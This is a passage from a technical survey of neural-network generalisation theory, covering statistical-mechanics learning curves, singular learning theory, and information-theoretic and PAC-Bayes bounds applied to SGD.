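| Entropy-SGD with added noise (Dziugaite and Roy) | 2 | 2% | 3% | the search for the prior has converged |

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network is worse than the SGLD ladder's, but its bound is tighter because at its higher temperature the complexity term is about a seventh as large in nats. Among the ten-class results, the only bound that holds without any assumption about sampling is the loosest.

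## Predicting the test error with statistical mechanics

The bounds on MNIST at the end of the previous section are between 1.5 and 7 times the measured test errors. Some of this gap arises because a PAC-Bayes bound has to hold even for the least favourable data distribution. Statistical physicists instead assume a specific model of how the data are generated, let the numbers of weights and examples grow together, and calculate the typical test error of a network drawn from the Gibbs distribution. This prediction can be too low or too high, and it applies only to data of the assumed kind.

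### The test error as a derivative

Add a second term to the exponent of the partition function, the true error multiplied by a number h:

$$Z(h)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[e^{-\beta\hat L(w)-hL(w)}\right],\qquad -\frac{d}{dh}\ln Z(h)\Big|_{h=0}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim G_\beta}[L(w)].$$

The derivative is the mean true error of a network drawn from the Gibbs distribution, just as the derivative with respect to β gave the mean training loss. Averaging ln Z(h) over training sets and then differentiating gives the expected test error. This requires a formula for L(w), so the calculation must start from an assumption about the data.

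Physicists call the average of ln Z the quenched average, because the data stay frozen while the weights fluctuate. It is hard to compute. The annealed average, which takes the logarithm after averaging Z, is much easier. For fixed weights the examples are independent, so the average over training sets splits into n equal factors. If the training loss is the error rate,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{-\beta\hat L(w)}\right]=\left[1-\left(1-e^{-\beta/n}\right)L(w)\right]^n,$$

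which depends on the weights only through their true error. As β goes to infinity, this becomes (1 − L(w))ⁿ, the probability that w classifies all n examples correctly.

The annealed average is never smaller than the quenched one, and the two can differ a lot. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain the difference in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* with products of random numbers. If 100 independent numbers are each 1 or 2 with equal probability, their typical product is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, but the mean product is 1.5¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁷, because a few products with unusually many 2s dominate it. Similarly, a few training sets that many weight settings fit can dominate the mean of Z.

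### A perceptron with weights of plus or minus one

The standard example is a perceptron, which classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. Suppose each of its d weights is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron of this kind labels n random Gaussian inputs, and another such perceptron, the "student", learns from these labelled examples. The prior is uniform over the 2^d possible students. At β = ∞, the Gibbs distribution is uniform over the students that fit every example.

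Let R be the overlap of student and teacher, the average product of their corresponding weights, so that a fraction (1 + R)/2 of the weights agree. The two perceptrons disagree on inputs that fall between their decision boundaries, which gives the student a true error of

$$\varepsilon(R)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

An overlap of 0 means an error of 50%, and an overlap of 0.7 means 25%. The number of students with overlap R is about exp(d·s(R)), where the entropy s is

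$$s(R)=-\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2}-\frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}.$$

Each of them fits all n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The expected number that do so is therefore

$$\exp\left\{d\left[s(R)+\frac nd\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(R)\big)\right]\right\}.$$

Entropy favours a small overlap, where there are many students, while the data favour a large one. With few examples the bracket is positive over a wide range of R, and nearly all the students that fit are at its peak. The bracket is zero at R = 1, because the only student there is the teacher, which always fits. More examples lower the peak, which reaches zero at n/d = 1.448 and R = 0.70. Above that ratio the expected number of wrong students that fit tends to zero, so the annealed average predicts that the error jumps from 25% to zero there. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*,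 put the transition at 1.44797 for inputs whose components are also ±1.

For a typical training set the jump comes earlier. Physicists calculate the quenched average with the replica method, which rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\ln Z]=\lim_{m\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[Z^m]-1}{m}.$$

When m is a whole number, Zᵐ is the partition function of m students that share one training set, and averaging it over the data is little harder than averaging Z. The average leaves the students coupled through their overlaps with one another and with the teacher. The simplest version of the method assumes that all pairs of students have the same overlap, finds the overlap that dominates the average when d is large, and extends the formula from whole numbers to m = 0. Here the teacher is statistically equivalent to another draw from the Gibbs distribution, so two students overlap as much with each other as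 with the teacher, and only one overlap remains to be found.

Lucibello and Malatesta's formula for the quenched entropy reaches zero at n/d = 1.245. Just below this ratio, a typical student that fits the data has an error of about 26%, while just above it only the teacher fits. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the same threshold. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) quote 1.249 in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, but the replica equations support 1.245. Their main result is a proof, by a different method, that the replica formula is correct for models of this type.

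When n/d is between 1.245 and 1.448, the two averages give very different results. With d = 1,000 and n = 1,300, the expected number of wrong students that fit is about e⁴⁶, or 10²⁰, but a typical training set leaves none. The expected number comes entirely from rare training sets that leave enormous numbers of wrong students.

### Temperature, and labels that no student can match

Raising the temperature moves the jump in test error but does not remove it. When β is much smaller than n, the annealed exponent simplifies to s(R) − (β/d)ε(R), which does not depend on the number of examples. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* credits this high-temperature limit to Seung and colleagues. The entropy and energy terms balance at β/d = 1.70, where the error jumps from 30% to zero. A student with 1,000 weights and plenty of data therefore matches the teacher perfectly once β exceeds about 1,700.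 With n = 50,000 and β = 2,000, the predicted error is zero, while the bound β/(2n), which ignores the labels, allows 2%.

*Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991) reports that this perceptron jumps to perfect generalisation at every temperature. Its Monte Carlo simulations confirmed the approximate theory quantitatively at high temperature and qualitatively at low temperature.

Seung and colleagues compared both approximations with the replica theory. When some student can match the target rule exactly, the annealed and high-temperature approximations predict the learning curve very well. When none can, they generally get its shape wrong, because averaging Z before taking the logarithm in effect lets the data adapt to the weights. If the labels are coin flips, for example, each of the 2ᵈ students fits n of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that fit is 2^(d−n), which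 stays above 1 until n = d. The quenched calculation gives the true limit, n = 0.833d, which mathematicians proved in 2024. Seung and colleagues also found that, for rules that no student can match, the test error can fall as the temperature rises.

### From expected numbers to a guarantee

The annealed average is only an approximation to the typical case, but it gives a rigorous bound. The probability that at least one bad student fits the data cannot exceed the expected number of bad students that do. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, built a theory of learning curves on this fact. They sort the students into shells of equal true error, bound the number in each shell by an entropy function, and add up the expected survivors. For the ±1 perceptron, the entropy as a function of the error ε is s(cos πε). The largest error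 at which the two curves

$$s(\cos\pi\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac nd\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

cross is a limit on the error. As n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the probability that every student that fits the data stays below this limit, up to an arbitrarily small margin, tends to 1. The guarantee covers any algorithm that fits the training set, whether or not it samples a Gibbs distribution.

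The table gives the errors that follow from the three calculations.

| n/d | Annealed prediction | Quenched prediction | Bound for every student that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 41% | above 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 50% |
| 1.24 | 29% | 26% | 41% |
| 1.3 | 28% | 0 | 38% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 0 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by error matters because the usual argument for a finite class assigns every bad student the smallest error that counts as bad. With d = 1,000, the wrong student closest to the teacher has an error of 2%, and ruling out all wrong students takes about 34,000 examples by the usual argument but about 1,450 by the shell argument. PAC-Bayes has the same weakness here, because the theorem cannot take into account that no student has an error between zero and 2%. At n = 1,500 only the teacher fits, so the KL divergence from the uniform prior is 1,000 ln 2 = 693 nats,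 and the coin-flip form of the bound with δ = 0.01 certifies an error of at most 37%.

Haussler and colleagues also show that the error bound can depend strongly on the target. Suppose each student is the logical AND of some subset of N yes-or-no variables, and the inputs are random. If the true answer is always "yes", each example eliminates about half of the remaining variables, so about log₂N examples suffice, or 10 for N = 1,000. If the true answer is always "no", the error bound falls gradually. A bound based only on the number of students, 2^N, gives about N examples in the first case, which is a hundred times too many for N = 1,000. The sharper result requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, and the theory covers only classes with finitely many members.

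### Networks trained with noisy gradients

Langevin training applies when the weights vary continuously. Take a network with output f(x), the loss ½(y − f(x))² and a Gaussian prior. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so predicting the test error requires only the distribution of the outputs under the prior. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is a sum of many small contributions, so the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance, called the kernel, is determined by the architecture. Naveh and colleagues (2021) showed that noisy-gradient training with weight decay leads to regression with this kernel when the width is infinite, and they calculated the leading correction for finite width.

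When the width N is comparable to n, the correction is no longer small. For one hidden layer, the theory keeps the kernel and multiplies it by a single number s. The expected squared error on a new example (x₀, y₀) is then

$$\left(y_0-s\,k^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}y\right)^2+s\,k_0-s^2\,k^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}k,\qquad A=sK+\frac n\beta I.$$

Here y is the list of training labels, K is the n × n kernel matrix for the training inputs, k contains the kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, and k₀ is the kernel value of the new input with itself. The squared term is the error of the average prediction, and the remaining terms are the variance between networks drawn from the Gibbs distribution. The temperature appears in n/β, which acts like noise in the labels.

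Li and Sompolinsky (2021) found this kind of rescaling in deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, by integrating out the weights layer by layer from output to input. Pacelli and colleagues (2023) obtained it for one hidden layer with a general activation function, but the case of several nonlinear layers remained open. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) treat that case in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* by assuming that the matrix of products between hidden-layer activations fluctuates like the sample covariance of N Gaussian vectors. The theory then needs at most one rescaling factor per layer.

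For one hidden layer, this assumption means that an untrained network behaves like a draw from the infinitely wide network multiplied by √s, where s has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/N), or 0.1 at N = 200. Training shifts s towards values that make the labels likely. At low temperature it settles at the positive solution of

$$s^2-\left(1-\frac nN\right)s-\frac nN\,u=0,\qquad u=\frac1n\,y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y.$$

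The number u measures how the labels compare with those expected under the kernel, and is about 1 for labels drawn from the prior. When u = 1, s = 1 and the finite width has no effect. With n = 1,000, N = 200 and u = 0.2, s is 0.24. At low temperature the average prediction does not depend on s, but the variance is proportional to it, so this network has about a quarter of the variance of an infinitely wide one.

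Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST with networks of 200 units per layer, varying the depth and the number of training examples. They sampled at β = 10n with Langevin steps and separately with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Across these runs the theory explained 99.3% of the variation in training loss and 99.9% of the variation in test error, while the infinite-width theory did worse. Agreement was good overall for depths up to about ten layers and about 1,000 training examples, and on other datasets and activation functions, but it deteriorated when depth and sample size were both large. In networks with more than five layers, they also found metastable states, where a chain can stay for a long time without reaching equilibrium.

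### Networks that learn features

In a network described by a rescaled kernel, the measure of similarity between inputs hardly adapts to the task. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, argue that fully connected networks can do little better while n is only proportional to the width. They study the case where n is proportional to d², where d is now the input dimension. The hidden layers have widths proportional to d, so there are about as many examples as weights.

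A teacher network with random weights labels the data, and a student network with the same architecture uses the true prior and noise level. With little data, the student's hidden units have no overlap with the teacher's. Beyond a critical amount of data, the student's units "specialise", each aligning with a particular teacher unit. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input specialise first. In a test with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, specialised networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo outperformed a model with fixed random features, although that model had about three times as many parameters.

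Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, work out which features a student can learn from a given amount of data. The teacher has one hidden layer of k units, and unit i contributes to the output with strength vᵢ. With label noise of variance Δ and a test error of ε, the student can learn unit i only if

$$\frac nd\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

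exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. This ratio measures signal against noise, and units that the student has not yet learned count as noise through ε. As n grows, units cross the threshold one after another, and the error drops a little each time. If k_c of them have crossed, the error is of order k_c d/n, provided the strengths fall quickly enough.

If the strengths fall as 1/i, the number of learnable units grows as √(n/d), so with four times as much data the student learns twice as many units and its error halves. Once the student has learned all k units, which takes on the order of two million examples for k = 100 and d = 200, the error falls as 1/n.

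Here ε is the error of the prediction averaged over the whole posterior, which is a Gibbs distribution with β = n/Δ for the loss used above. A single network drawn from this posterior has twice that error, because the teacher is statistically another draw from it, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

The theory agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in every setting Nguyen and Barbier tested, with d around 100 to 200. The derivation is not a proof, and it assumes that each student unit overlaps appreciably with only one teacher unit, which they prove only when all the strengths are equal.

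### Singular learning theory

All these calculations let the network grow with the data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory keeps the network fixed while n grows. It measures complexity by the prior probability of the weights whose true loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε this probability shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

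If the loss curves upward in all d weight directions around its minimum, λ = d/2. Flat directions lower λ. For example, with two weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, the loss w₁² + w₂² is below 0.0001 in a disc with 0.008% of the prior probability, and λ = 1. The loss (w₁w₂)² is below 0.0001 in a cross along the two axes with 5.6% of the prior probability, and λ = 1/2. Neural networks resemble the second case, because many weight settings compute the same function.

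At the Bayesian temperature, β = n, the free energy of a fixed model grows as

$$-\ln Z_n\approx n L_{\min}+\lambda\ln n,$$

where L_min is the lowest achievable loss, apart from random fluctuations in the training loss and smaller terms. The test error follows from how much the free energy rises when one more example arrives. Because Z is the average of a product of likelihoods, the ratio Z_{n+1}/Z_n is the probability that the posterior assigns to the new example. The expected rise is therefore the loss of the averaged prediction on new data, which equals

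$$L_{\min}+\lambda\ln(n+1)-\lambda\ln n\approx L_{\min}+\frac\lambda n.$$

With n = 50,000 and λ = 500, the excess loss of the averaged prediction is 0.01 nats. A single draw from the posterior does worse. In a model with no flat directions, its excess loss is d/n, compared with d/(2n) for the averaged prediction.

Researchers estimate λ for trained networks with SGLD. By thermodynamic integration, a free energy that grows as λ ln β implies

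$$\lambda\approx\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{G_\beta}[\hat L]-\hat L(w^*)\right),$$

where w\* is the trained network and the chain starts there, held nearby by a Gaussian prior. In a quadratic valley with q curved directions, this gives q/2, matching the earlier result that noise raises the loss by q/(2β). A common choice is β = n/ln n, or about 4,600 for n = 50,000. If the chain's average loss is then 0.02 above that of the trained network, λ is about 92. The estimate describes only the valley that the chain explores, and a step size that is too large heats the chain and makes λ look bigger than it is.

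### Finite-sample bounds from the learning coefficient

The growth law λ ln n holds in the limit of large n, with no explicit control of the error at any given n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, derive a bound that holds for finite samples. They require the excess loss of any weight setting to fluctuate little when its average is small. This lets them replace the training loss in the partition function with the true loss, which is not random, and then apply Watanabe's theory to the result. At the inverse temperature β = n/V that makes the leading factor smallest, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

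$$\mathbb{E}_{G_\beta}[L]-L_{\min}\le\frac{4V}{n}\left(\lambda\ln n+\ln\frac2\delta+C\right),$$

where V measures the fluctuations and C does not depend on n. For squared error, with outputs between −B and B and noise of variance parameter σ², V is 32B² + 4σ².

The coefficient λ can be far smaller than the size of the network suggests. For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use a known upper bound on λ, which is half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5 even if the trained network has a million.

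The constants weaken the guarantee. With B = 1, σ² = 0.1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, V is 32.4 and the temperature is high, at β = 0.03n. Without C, the bound on the excess squared error is 0.87, compared with at most 1 for always predicting zero.

The paper does not calculate C for networks, but it gives the order of magnitude of C for another of its examples, the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a sample of its entries. For a 1,000 × 50 matrix of rank 2, modelled as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10, the coefficient λ is 1,240, while half the number of parameters is 5,250. But C is of order 10² × 1,050 times a logarithm, or more than a million, while λ ln n is about 13,000 at n = 50,000. In this example the theorem describes how the error eventually falls, but gives little information about the error at practical sample sizes.

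### Assumptions about data, size and equilibrium

| Result | Data | Size | Distribution of the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quenched ±1 perceptron | independent random inputs, labels from a teacher of the same kind | n/d fixed, both large | uniform over students that fit | proved |
| Haussler and colleagues | known input distribution, target in a finite class | sample and class grow together | any student that fits | proved |
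| Baglioni and colleagues | a given training set | width comparable to n | Gibbs | approximate; exact for linear networks |
| Barbier, Camilli and colleagues; Nguyen and Barbier | Gaussian inputs, teacher of the same architecture | width proportional to input dimension, n much larger | Bayesian posterior with known noise | heuristic |
| Singular learning theory | independent examples, smoothness conditions on the loss | fixed network, n very large | Bayesian posterior | proved as n goes to infinity |
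| Wang and Yang | independent examples, excess loss with limited fluctuations | any n, with an often unknown constant | Gibbs with β below a fixed fraction of n | proved |

Apart from the theorem of Haussler and colleagues, every result in the table describes an equilibrium and does not establish whether training reaches it. In the ±1 perceptron, for example, the teacher is the only solution above n/d = 1.245, but according to Lucibello and Malatesta the state of poor generalisation remains locally stable up to about 1.492. Between these values, a local search can stay in that state even though the data determine the teacher.

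The simulations that support the feature-learning theories are designed to avoid this problem. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues started their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains close to the teacher's weights, and Nguyen and Barbier copied the teacher's learnable units into the starting point. These runs confirm that the predicted state exists and has the predicted error, but they do not show that a chain started from random weights would find it. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues report that practical algorithms can get stuck at the worse solutions their theory also predicts, and that this depends on the target, particularly on whether its output weights take only discrete values.

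## Applying the results to networks trained with ordinary SGD

Practitioners train most networks without injected noise, so bounds for Langevin dynamics or the Gibbs distribution do not apply to them directly. Researchers can carry the results over by putting an effective temperature into a Langevin bound, comparing SGD with a hypothetical copy of itself that has added noise, or checking whether SGD and a Gibbs sampler produce similar networks.

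### Substituting B/η for the inverse temperature

Minibatch noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/B, so the simplest approach is to replace β with B/η. With B = 128 and η = 0.1, this gives β = 1,280, or about 0.026n for n = 50,000. For ten classes and an untrained loss of ln 10, the second-law bound then limits the generalisation gap in error rate to 0.17 with 99% probability, which would be a good result for a network that fits its training set.

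Matching Langevin noise to SGD noise in a given direction requires β = 2B/(ηc), where c is the variance of the per-example gradients in that direction. Substituting β = B/η therefore assumes c = 2 in every direction, and the resulting number depends on that assumption.

| Gradient variance c | Matching β | Bound on the average gap, β/(2n) | Second-law bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (β = B/η) | 1,280 | 0.013 | 0.17 |
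| 1 | 2,560 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 25,600 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 256,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For a network with 1.65 million weights, c = 2 in every direction means a total gradient variance of 3.3 million. If the total is 10, as in an earlier example, c averages 0.000006 and the matching β is about 8,400n.

The substituted bound fails on random labels, so it cannot be a guarantee. If SGD with these settings memorises random labels in ten classes, the true gap is 0.9, but the formula still gives 0.17, because B, η, n and the untrained loss have not changed. The error comes from holding the temperature fixed. As a network fits its examples, their gradients shrink, so c falls and the matching β rises without limit. The substitution is therefore least accurate for networks that fit their training data closely, which is where a bound is most needed.

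The two parts of the substituted formula also rest on incompatible assumptions. The effective temperature comes from an analysis near one minimum, where the noise is roughly constant. The second-law bound requires isotropic noise from the first step, which minibatch sampling does not produce, and initial weights drawn from the prior that the weight decay implies. At β = 1,280, a typical weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005 implies a prior variance of 1.6 per weight. If the initial variance is 1/256, the mismatch adds 2.5 nats per weight, or about 4 million nats in all.

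What survives is a prediction about direction: smaller batches and larger steps should shrink the gap. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, use the substitution in this spirit. A diffusion model generates images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise to them, and it relies on a network trained to estimate the direction of the reversal. The paper applies the path-based SGLD bound of Mou and colleagues to that network's loss, which gives a gap of order

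$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta\beta\,\langle\|g\|^2\rangle}{n}},$$

where ⟨‖g‖²⟩ is the average squared gradient norm over the run. On a four-dimensional mixture of nine Gaussians trained with SGLD, this quantity was larger than the measured gap but correlated well with it, especially at large β.

For the Adam optimiser, Dupuis and colleagues replace β with B/η. The step size cancels, leaving B⟨‖g‖²⟩, which they average over the last 200 gradients. Across learning rates and batch sizes, this indicator correlated very well with the generalisation gap on butterfly and flower photographs. On MNIST the correlation was strong for most settings, and the indicator seemed more relevant for runs closer to convergence. Dupuis and colleagues state that the theory does not rigorously apply to SGD or Adam, and present the gradient norm as an indicator.

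The indicator might work near a minimum because the full gradient is small there. The squared norm of a minibatch gradient is then about tr C/B, where tr C is the total variance of the per-example gradients, and multiplying by B gives tr C. The indicator therefore mostly measures how much the gradients vary between examples, which B/η alone does not capture.

### An imagined noisy copy of SGD

The virtual-noise method keeps SGD as it is and adds noise only in the proof. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced it to get around the fact that the weights of noiseless SGD can carry infinite information about the data. Alongside the real weights w, imagine a copy that follows

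$$\tilde w_{k+1}=\tilde w_k-\eta\,g_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

SGD computes the gradient g_k at its own weights, not at the copy's. The copy therefore always equals the SGD weights plus accumulated noise, and the noise does not affect the SGD trajectory.

The proof has two parts. The copy makes Gaussian steps, so the step-by-step sum used for SGLD bounds the information it holds about the data, with the gradient of the true loss at the copy's weights as the reference. Returning from the copy to the real weights then costs the difference between how much the noise changes the training loss and how much it changes the true loss. The result is

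$$\left|\mathbb E[L-\hat L]\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{4R^2}{n}\sum_k\frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E[V_k+\Gamma_k]}+\text{(cost of returning)},$$

where R measures the spread of the loss and is at most 1/2 for a loss in [0,1]. V_k is the mean squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the gradient of the true loss. Γ_k measures how much the gradient of the true loss changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. The cost of returning is small if the final weights lie in a flat region. Larger σ reduces the first term and raises the second, and since the noise is imaginary, one may choose the best σ without retraining.

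Increasing σ does not shrink the Γ part of the bound, because Γ_k grows in proportion to σ² and cancels the σ² in the denominator. For example, on a quadratic loss with a single direction of curvature 10, one pass of 390 steps at η = 0.1 over 50,000 examples makes the Γ part 1.2 for any σ.

Neu and colleagues bound the generalisation gap for a single pass over the data with a smooth loss. For small minibatches, the step size must shrink to order 1/n, which would be 0.00002 here, and the bound then falls as n^(−1/3). If the minibatch size and the number of steps are both of order √n and the step size is of order 1/√n, the bound falls as 1/√n. The constants depend on the number of weights d. In both cases the bound contains a term of order √(d/n), which is 5.7 for 1.65 million weights if the smoothness constant is 1.

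The bound from the virtual-noise theorem also improves as the batch grows, up to a size of about √n. The paper that proves it acknowledges that this contradicts common experience, since large batches often generalise worse. The B/η substitution predicts the observed direction of the effect, but it has no proof.

### Letting the imagined noise adapt to the run

In the theorem above, σ may vary from step to step, but only on a schedule fixed in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, Partohaghighi (2026) lets the covariance Σ_k of the imagined noise depend on earlier steps of the run, for example through a moving average of squared gradients, so that the noise can be larger where gradients fluctuate and smaller where the loss is sharp.

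Adaptive noise leaks information of its own, because its shape depends on the training data. The reference run must use some covariance Σ_k^ref that it can construct without seeing those data, and the bound becomes

$$\left|\mathbb E[L-\hat L]\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\sum_k\Big(2\eta^2\,\mathbb E[V_k+\Gamma_k]+C_k\Big)}+\text{(cost of returning)},$$

$$C_k=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma_k^{\mathrm{ref}})^{-1}\Sigma_k\big)-d+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_k^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\det\Sigma_k}\right].$$

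V_k and Γ_k now measure distances relative to the reference covariance. (Partohaghighi's proof shows that the factor of 2 before η² is unnecessary, and dropping it lowers the 1.2 above to 0.87.) C_k is the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same mean and different covariances. It is zero if the reference run can reconstruct Σ_k, for example when Σ_k follows a fixed schedule or can be computed from the noisy copy's own path.

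Otherwise C_k can be large in a large network. If the actual variance exceeds the reference by 1% in each of 1.65 million weights, C_k is 41 nats per step. Over 390 steps this adds 16,000 nats, which makes the bound at least 0.4 for n = 50,000 and a loss in [0,1]. A 10% mismatch adds 3,900 nats per step. The theorem therefore helps only if the adaptation is nearly predictable without the data, or if it changes few directions.

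The paper also describes how to estimate the terms from a recorded training run, and treats the estimates as diagnostics rather than certified bounds. SGD reuses its examples after the first pass, so the term V_k then includes the difference between the training gradient and the true gradient as well as minibatch noise. Comparing two halves of a minibatch measures only the noise. The theorem covers ordinary SGD, with adaptive noise that exists only in the analysis, and does not extend to Adam, whose actual updates are adaptive.

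### Bringing in flatness

A simpler version of the argument adds all the noise at the end of training. Let u be the total displacement of the weights in one run minus its average over runs and training sets, and let D be the mean of ‖u‖². Noise of variance s² in every direction limits the information in the noisy weights to D/(2s²). To second order, the cost of returning is s²h/2, where h is the trace of the Hessian of the training loss minus that of the true loss. Choosing the best s gives

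$$\mathbb E[L-\hat L]\lesssim\frac32\left(\frac{R^2Dh}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With R = 1/2, n = 50,000 and D = 100, the bound is 0.55 for h = 100 and 0.12 for h = 1. It depends on flatness through the cube root of h, so a hundredfold reduction in h tightens it by less than a factor of five.

PAC-Bayes bounds that spread a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights have a similar difficulty. Suppose the training loss has a Hessian trace of 1,000 and the cloud may raise the loss by at most 0.1. The cloud's variance can then be at most 0.0002 per weight. If the trained weights are a distance of 10 from the centre of a prior with the same variance, the KL divergence is 250,000 nats, five times n. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives a certificate of this kind from an exact accounting of SGD's steps. If the prior is isotropic and fixed without the data, this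 certificate says nothing useful about a large network, except in the unlikely case that the loss curves about equally in almost every weight direction.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, start from an experiment in which earlier bounds fail. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. As the batch size decreased, the measured generalisation gap fell, but Wang and Mao's (2022) virtual-noise bound, which is tighter than the original, rose. The part of the bound that depends on curvature followed the measured gap to some extent, but the part that sums gradient variance did not.

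Their remedy is to move the final weights by a vector G before adding noise, where G may depend on everything in the run, including the training data. With ξ the noise, the simplified form of their inequality is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[L-\hat L]\le\;&\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{ns^2}\,\mathbb E\|u+G\|^2}\\&+\mathbb E\big[\hat L(w+G+\xi)-\hat L(w)\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(w+G+\xi)-L(w)\big].\end{aligned}$$

A good G cancels u along flat directions, where moving the weights hardly changes either loss, and leaves u unchanged along sharp directions. The bound is then small if runs on different training sets differ mainly along flat directions.

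Peng and colleagues estimated the bound from six networks per setting, each trained on a different random split of the data. They varied the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay. The bound followed the measured generalisation gap in cross-entropy as the batch size changed, and they report that it was only a few per cent above the true gap across settings.

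This agreement is less informative than it looks. If G = −u, the first term is zero and the moved weights no longer depend on the training data. Their training loss and true loss are then equal on average, so the right-hand side reduces to the gap itself and the bound is trivial. The main experiments set the parameter that controls this trade-off to 10⁹, which pushes G almost all the way to −u. This leaves a second-order approximation of the gap, computed with gradients measured on held-out images. The paper acknowledges that the information terms nearly vanish in its experiments and that its main limitation is the reliance on gradients of the true loss.

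The method gives a new result for convex losses with bounded gradients, though neural network losses are not convex. For some of these convex problems, earlier information-theoretic bounds stay constant as n grows, while this one recovers the known 1/√n rate for gradient descent.

### Whether SGD and a Gibbs sampler find the same functions

The third approach compares predictions rather than weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues estimated two probabilities for each way of labelling a small test set. The first was the probability that SGD, started from random weights and trained until it fitted the training set, would produce that labelling. They estimated it by training the same architecture many times and counting how often each labelling appeared. The second was the probability that randomly drawn weights would produce the labelling, given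 that they fit the training set. They estimated this with a Gaussian-process approximation, which treats the network as very wide. A typical experiment had 10,000 training images in two classes and 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ labellings.

The two probabilities correlated strongly across architectures and datasets, and the Bayesian one was much higher for labellings with low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture's bias towards simple functions, more than any special property of SGD, explains most of the generalisation. They also found smaller differences that depended on the batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

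A guarantee for the Gibbs sampler would carry over to SGD, with a slightly weaker bound, if SGD produced no function more than K times as often as the sampler does, for some moderate K. The log-ratio in the single-draw PAC-Bayes bound would then rise by at most ln K. For K = 1,000 this is 6.9 nats, which raises the bound on the true error by at most 0.07 percentage points, given 10,000 training images and a perfect fit. The two sets of probabilities therefore need not agree closely over many orders of magnitude, but the condition must hold for every function that SGD can produce. Repeated training can check it only for labellings that recur, and a match on 100 images does not establish a match on all possible inputs.

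Later experiments made the comparison without the Gaussian-process approximation. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until a network fit the training set. This samples exactly from a Gibbs distribution for the error rate at β = ∞, with the sampling distribution as the prior. The method is feasible only with very few training examples, and in that setting the sampled networks had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Peleg and Hein (2024) made the same kind of comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They report that widening a network improved generalisation because of SGD, not the architecture, whereas extra depth harmed generalisation in both SGD-trained and randomly sampled networks.

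Evidence from larger networks also limits the claim, because the choice of algorithm can matter a good deal when the training set is large. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, gradient descent without noise was 14 percentage points less accurate than SGD on the same architecture.

In a more direct test, Maurer and colleagues trained six networks with SGD on 8,000 images and compared the test errors with their calibrated bound, which integrates the training errors of SGLD over temperature. The table repeats the earlier SGLD results at β = 64,000 for comparison.

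| Data | Network | SGD test error | SGLD test error | SGLD bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST | three hidden layers | 3.6% | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | three hidden layers | 14.2% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
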